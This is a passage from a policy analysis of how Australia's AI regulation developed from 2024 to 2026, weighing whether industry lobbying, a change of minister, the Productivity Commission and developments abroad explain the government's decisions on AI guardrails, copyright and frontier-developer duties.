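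| Incidents | Records, and information shared between supplier and customer | Rapid notification to the government |
| People affected by AI decisions | Notice that AI is involved, and a way to complain | No equivalent among the announced duties |
| Enforcement | Existing regulators or a new one, depending on the legal option | A new regulator with significant penalties |

In the hiring example, neither the retailer nor the company that sells it the ranking tool would have any new duties. Only the maker of the underlying model might have them, if the model is advanced enough. The announced duties concern safety and security, so an outside evaluator might check whether the model can break into computers but not whether it ranks women fairly.

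However, the government has now proposed an AI-specific law for the largest developers, with its own regulator and duties that apply before harm occurs, an approach it avoided in December 2025. The proposal's structure resembles the Senate committee's preferred option, but it covers only a few companies. It is also compatible with the Productivity Commission's view of AI-specific law as a last resort, since no existing regulator supervises how a company trains a frontier model.

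The joint committee's final report, later in November, did not recommend extending binding rules to ordinary employers either. Its more than 40 recommendations included support for the new regulator and a request that the government encourage employers to consult workers before introducing AI tools, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. It also recommended helping small and medium-sized firms that lack the money or staff to adopt AI, a concern Ai Group had raised repeatedly in 2024. None of the recommendations has become law.

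Ai Group does not appear to have responded publicly to the November announcement. Its members are mostly users of AI, to whom the new duties would not apply, but that does not establish that Ai Group supports the duties. The closest it came to a view on incident reporting was in October 2024, when it proposed a central government repository for test results and serious incidents.

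## How far industry lobbying shaped the outcome

Several business groups had asked for what the National AI Plan contained, but that alone does not show that their lobbying produced it. Comparing their requests with the government's decisions is enough to establish whether business got what it asked for. Showing that business pressure caused the result would require evidence that ministers would otherwise have decided differently, such as internal documents, testimony from people involved, or a change of direction soon after contact with lobbyists. Showing that Ai Group's pressure in particular caused it would also require some sign that Ai Group achieved something other business groups would not have achieved without it.

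### What business asked for

The outcome most closely matched the requests of the Business Council of Australia (BCA), which represents large companies. The BCA's *National AI Plan an important step forward* listed seven actions that the BCA had advocated and the plan had adopted, including an AI Safety Institute, investment in data centres and skills, and regulation based on existing laws "rather than creating a standalone AI Act". Lobby groups have a reason to claim credit, and some of these actions had support well beyond business. The Gradient Institute, for example, had also wanted a national body to study advanced AI. But the plan did match the BCA's position against a standalone AI Act.

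The BCA objected, however, to the plan's "many references" to regulating AI at work, and wanted a gap analysis of existing protections before anyone proposed new law. The plan promised to analyse workplace law, so the BCA got the order it preferred but no guarantee about the result.

The match is looser for Ai Group. Its 2024 recommendation involved a framework law, and the plan contained none. The plan fits Ai Group's 2025 statements much better, but those came after the Productivity Commission had published its draft recommendations.

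Business opinion also changed. In September 2024 the technology industry's association, AIIA (2024), which had sat on the expert group advising the government on the guardrails, urged the government to enact them "as quickly as possible", preferably before the next election. By mid-2025 it was telling the Productivity Commission that it supported existing frameworks and that any new law should cover only high-risk uses. In its final report, the commission counted the AIIA among the groups that favoured delaying mandatory rules.

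The AIIA appealed to certainty both times. Ed Husic, the industry minister who proposed the guardrails, also did so when he announced them, writing in *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer* that business had asked for clarity. Either a finished law or a firm promise not to make one would provide that clarity, so a company's complaint about uncertainty does not show that it wanted the government to drop the guardrails.

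### Whom the Productivity Commission heard

In its interim report, the Productivity Commission listed 84 people and organisations it had met. They included the BCA, the Tech Council of Australia (an association of technology companies), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The commission also met the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the consumer group CHOICE, and several regulators and academics. Large technology companies had access, but so did some of their critics. The list does not record what anyone discussed, and because the inquiry also covered privacy, data sharing and financial reporting, some of the meetings may have had little to do with AI.

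Ai Group is not on the list. It filed response no. 48 of the 75 that the PC received to a questionnaire that opened in May 2025. This is presumably the text that Ai Group (2025) published in June as its response to all five of the PC's productivity inquiries. The only line under the heading on AI's productivity potential is "No questions for policy/peak respondents". The PC had apparently directed its AI questions at other kinds of respondents. However, the AIIA, also an industry association, commented on AI regulation in its questionnaire response, so Ai Group could probably have done the same.

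The June document does include general arguments about regulation. Ai Group wrote that duties imposed on large companies spread to their suppliers, which then have to satisfy several customers' versions of the same requirement. Its example was modern slavery reporting, but the argument would also have been a reasonable objection to the guardrail on sharing information along the supply chain. The PC did not use this argument in its case against the guardrails.

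On privacy, Ai Group stated a clear preference, and the PC recommended something else. Ai Group said in June that it "would be concerned about any changes" to privacy legislation, because businesses needed time to adopt the previous year's reforms. In August the PC proposed amending the Privacy Act to give businesses another way to comply. By December it wanted a new overarching duty and the eventual removal of the existing privacy principles. These proposals were meant to reduce red tape for business, but they were not what Ai Group had requested. In Ai Group's *Regulate behaviours not technology a welcome conclusion from the PC*, Willox complained about box-ticking, as the PC had just done in its interim report, so on privacy the PC may have influenced Ai Group more than the reverse.

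The PC did not cite Ai Group on AI regulation in either report. In the final report, it named ten organisations that favoured delay, including Amazon, the BCA, National Australia Bank, the Tech Council and the retail group Wesfarmers. It also named 14 that disagreed, including the ACTU, and another three that had reservations about a pause, including the Law Council of Australia. The submissions from the ten organisations came after the interim report, so they may have encouraged the PC to keep its position but could not have been the source of it.

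The PC did rely on other business evidence in the interim report. Besides the AIIA's and MYOB's complaints about uncertainty, it cited Montu, a company that uses AI in healthcare, and the bank Westpac, which had written in 2024 that financial services were already heavily regulated. Montu feared the government would restrict AI in healthcare without consulting the sector, but it also warned that a lack of clear regulation "creates risks of its own".

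None of these companies simply asked for no rules. The Productivity Commission used their evidence to describe a problem, but its solution closely followed its own proposal from January 2024. Its meetings in 2025 cannot explain a view it already held, although they might help explain why it went further and asked for a pause.

### The August roundtable

Two weeks after the interim report, the Treasurer held an Economic Reform Roundtable. Shortly before it began, nearly 30 associations, including Ai Group, the BCA, the Tech Council and the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (ACCI), issued a joint statement. They called for a 25% cut in red tape by 2030, faster project approvals, more investment and innovation, and tax reform that would not raise costs (Alliance of Industry Associations, 2025).

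AI was not among the four requests. The Business Council of Australia nevertheless claimed in *Productivity Commission provides the right middle ground on AI regulation* that an alliance of nearly 30 industry groups backed the Commission's approach. The associations' longer submission may have endorsed that approach, but the joint statement supports the claim only to the extent that an AI law counts as red tape.

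According to InnovationAus' *News Wrap*, Chalmers said the government would review gaps in AI regulation before considering a separate AI Act, and would make AI a "national priority". The PC had recommended this order. InnovationAus thought the approach also continued the regulatory analysis done under Husic, and that Labor had postponed its internal dispute over an AI Act.

Other reports suggested that the government had largely decided. In the newspaper article *Division in Albanese's Caucus as Government Moves to Halt AI Legislation*, four government sources, two of them ministers, said that Labor was moving away from new laws on AI's harms. Husic's successor, Tim Ayres, was working on a lighter model based mostly on existing rules. Startup Daily (2025) reported on 20 August that Labor MPs had split over the issue and tensions had grown since the Productivity Commission's report.

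If the government had largely made up its mind by late August, Ai Group must have done any persuading before then. Its main public statements on AI law up to that point were the media release about the interim report and two 2024 submissions, one of which accepted most of the guardrails. Ai Group could have gone further in private conversations with ministers, but there is no public evidence of them.

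Ai Group's most direct attack on AI regulation concerned the workforce. In August 2025, Jobs and Skills Australia, a government advisory body, published a study of generative AI. Its first four recommendations proposed that government centrally manage Australia's transition to AI and digital technology. Ai Group rejected them as "overregulation" in a joint statement with the BCA, ACCI and the Council of Small Business Organisations Australia. ACCI and the BCA had also argued that the existing duty to consult employees about major changes was adequate for AI. The statement is poor evidence of what Ai Group achieved alone, because the four associations acted together and were opposing a different proposal from the guardrails.

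Ai Group's *AI adoption will drive productivity we need sensible regulation to support it* announced a joint report with the National AI Centre. The report shows that Ai Group had a working relationship with the government, but it came out after the Productivity Commission had called for a pause.

### Allegations of capture

Critics quickly accused the Productivity Commission of serving the technology industry. Two days after the interim report, Digital Rights Watch argued in *Productivity Commission promotes big tech's regulatory agenda over the rights of Australians* (2025) that American corporations would benefit while ordinary Australians would be worse off. It cited polling in which 64% of Australians wanted stronger AI regulation. The ACTU said the Commission had "swallowed the arguments" of multinational technology companies, as reported in techpartner.news' *Productivity Commission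 calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption*.

The Productivity Commission's conclusion suited the multinational technology companies the critics were talking about, but that is not evidence that the companies persuaded it. The commission's 2024 papers suggest that they did not need to. Even if the critics were right about these companies, it would not follow that the Australian Industry Group, an association of Australian employers, had much influence.

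*Australia's new AI rules protect data centres, not citizens* (2026), an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, cites a released ministerial brief showing that Ayres met the Tech Council's chair, Scott Farquhar, in May 2025, the month Ayres took over the portfolio. The article acknowledges that this does not prove influence. New ministers routinely meet the main groups in their field, so the meeting shows little more than that the Tech Council had access to Ayres at an important time.

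AI companies were also lobbying on their own behalf. Inside Story reported in 2026 that they had been asking Australia for at least eighteen months for concessions on land, law, energy and water for data centres. Hope of attracting their investment is a plausible motive for the government to avoid strict AI rules, but the reported requests were about where and how to build data centres, which the guardrails did not cover.

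Husic's testimony is the most important because he had been in charge of the policy. He told ABC News (2026) that the government had "blinked in the face of Donald Trump". He said ministers were already under attack from Trump and Elon Musk over Australia's social media laws and chose to avoid another fight. He also accused large AI companies of wanting to push past any law in their way, but he offered this as a reason for tougher regulation and did not say that Australian business groups had stopped the guardrails.

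Husic's account has weaknesses, since he had left the ministry by the time the government settled on the plan and was defending his own proposal. Ayres denied that the Trump administration had anything to do with the decision and pointed to Australia's restrictions on social media for under-16s as proof that the government would regulate large technology companies. Those restrictions show that the government was sometimes willing to annoy Washington, but it may still have considered that risk in this case. Ayres also had an obvious interest in denying any such influence.

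### Explanations other than lobbying

The change of minister fits the timing of the shift well. After the May 2025 election, Husic lost his place in the ministry in a Labor factional deal. Fraser wrote that the guardrails proposal, the product of two and a half years of consultation and expert advice, "evaporated" with almost no explanation when Ayres replaced him. The change came nearly three months before the PC's interim report. Ayres later gave ABC News a reason, saying he was not convinced that an Act written in 2026 would be adequate for 2027, let alone 2030.

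The change of minister does not fully explain the shift, since lobbyists may have helped form the new minister's opinion. Progress had also been slow under his predecessor, Husic, who left the ministry eight months after publishing the proposal without having introduced a bill, despite the AIIA's plea for quick action.

The government's interest in productivity also influenced the outcome. Chalmers commissioned the PC's five inquiries in December 2024, while the guardrails were still government policy, and asked for reforms with measurable economic benefits. Those instructions made the inquiries likely to pay close attention to the costs of regulation. Business groups encouraged this thinking by campaigning against red tape, and this is probably how Ai Group contributed most, if it contributed at all. Such influence is hard to measure because it would affect many policies at once and leave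 little evidence in the debate on any one of them.

Developments abroad also made the guardrails look less attractive. The PC thought that Australia, which imports much of its AI, should generally follow other countries' rules. By August 2025 Canada's AI bill had stalled, the United States government was trying to remove regulatory barriers, and there were reports that the European Union might pause parts of its AI Act. The proposal would have aligned Australia with Europe and Canada in 2024, but a year later fewer countries seemed likely to have similar rules. Lobbying may have had an indirect effect, since the PC noted that the possible European pause followed pressure from industry.

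The minister doubted the value of an AI Act, and a Productivity Commission report recommended delay. Together, these are enough to explain the December plan. Businesses may still have influenced it, but the explanation does not require lobbyists to have changed anyone's mind.

### Where business lost

The technology industry lobbied for a change in copyright law and did not get it. The government ruled out the kind of exemption for AI training that the Tech Council had proposed, although the PC had asked in its interim report whether there was a case for one. In December the PC called any change to copyright law premature and recommended three years of monitoring. Farquhar was still campaigning in June 2026, when he argued that under existing law a company training AI in Australia would need a deal with "every single recording artist in the entire world".

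On copyright, the industry had faced organised opponents with money at stake. When the ACTU's secretary, Sally McManus, described talks with the Tech Council as a "breakthrough" in August 2025, creative bodies objected that copyright owners had not been included. The Australian Society of Authors and the Copyright Agency wanted AI companies to pay for licences, and News Corp Australia said that copyright law needed no change, according to *ACTU Claims of Agreement with Tech Firms over AI Training Dismissed* (2025). ABC News later reported a perception that ministers were divided on the subject. The guardrails also had defenders, including unions and digital rights groups, but no industry stood to lose revenue if the government abandoned them. Business lobbying may therefore have had more effect on the guardrails than on copyright.

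A general preference for existing law would be a simpler explanation for both decisions. The government kept the law it had when the alternative was an AI Act, which pleased the BCA, and when the alternative was a copyright exemption, which disappointed the Tech Council. The strength of the technology lobby would explain only the first decision.

The government's return to binding rules in 2026 is further evidence that access does not guarantee success, since neither investment nor cooperation earned companies an exemption. In April, Microsoft's chief executive met Albanese and announced a $25 billion investment in Australia. Less than three months later, Albanese announced mandatory standards for large data centres. Anthropic also signed a memorandum of understanding with the government in April, and by November the government was planning enforceable duties for all frontier AI companies.

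Most of Ai Group's members, by contrast, still face none of the duties proposed in 2024. Employer lobbying may partly explain this, but the Medicare breach involved a frontier developer, so it gave the government no new reason to regulate ordinary employers. A scandal over a widely used hiring tool would better test employers' influence.
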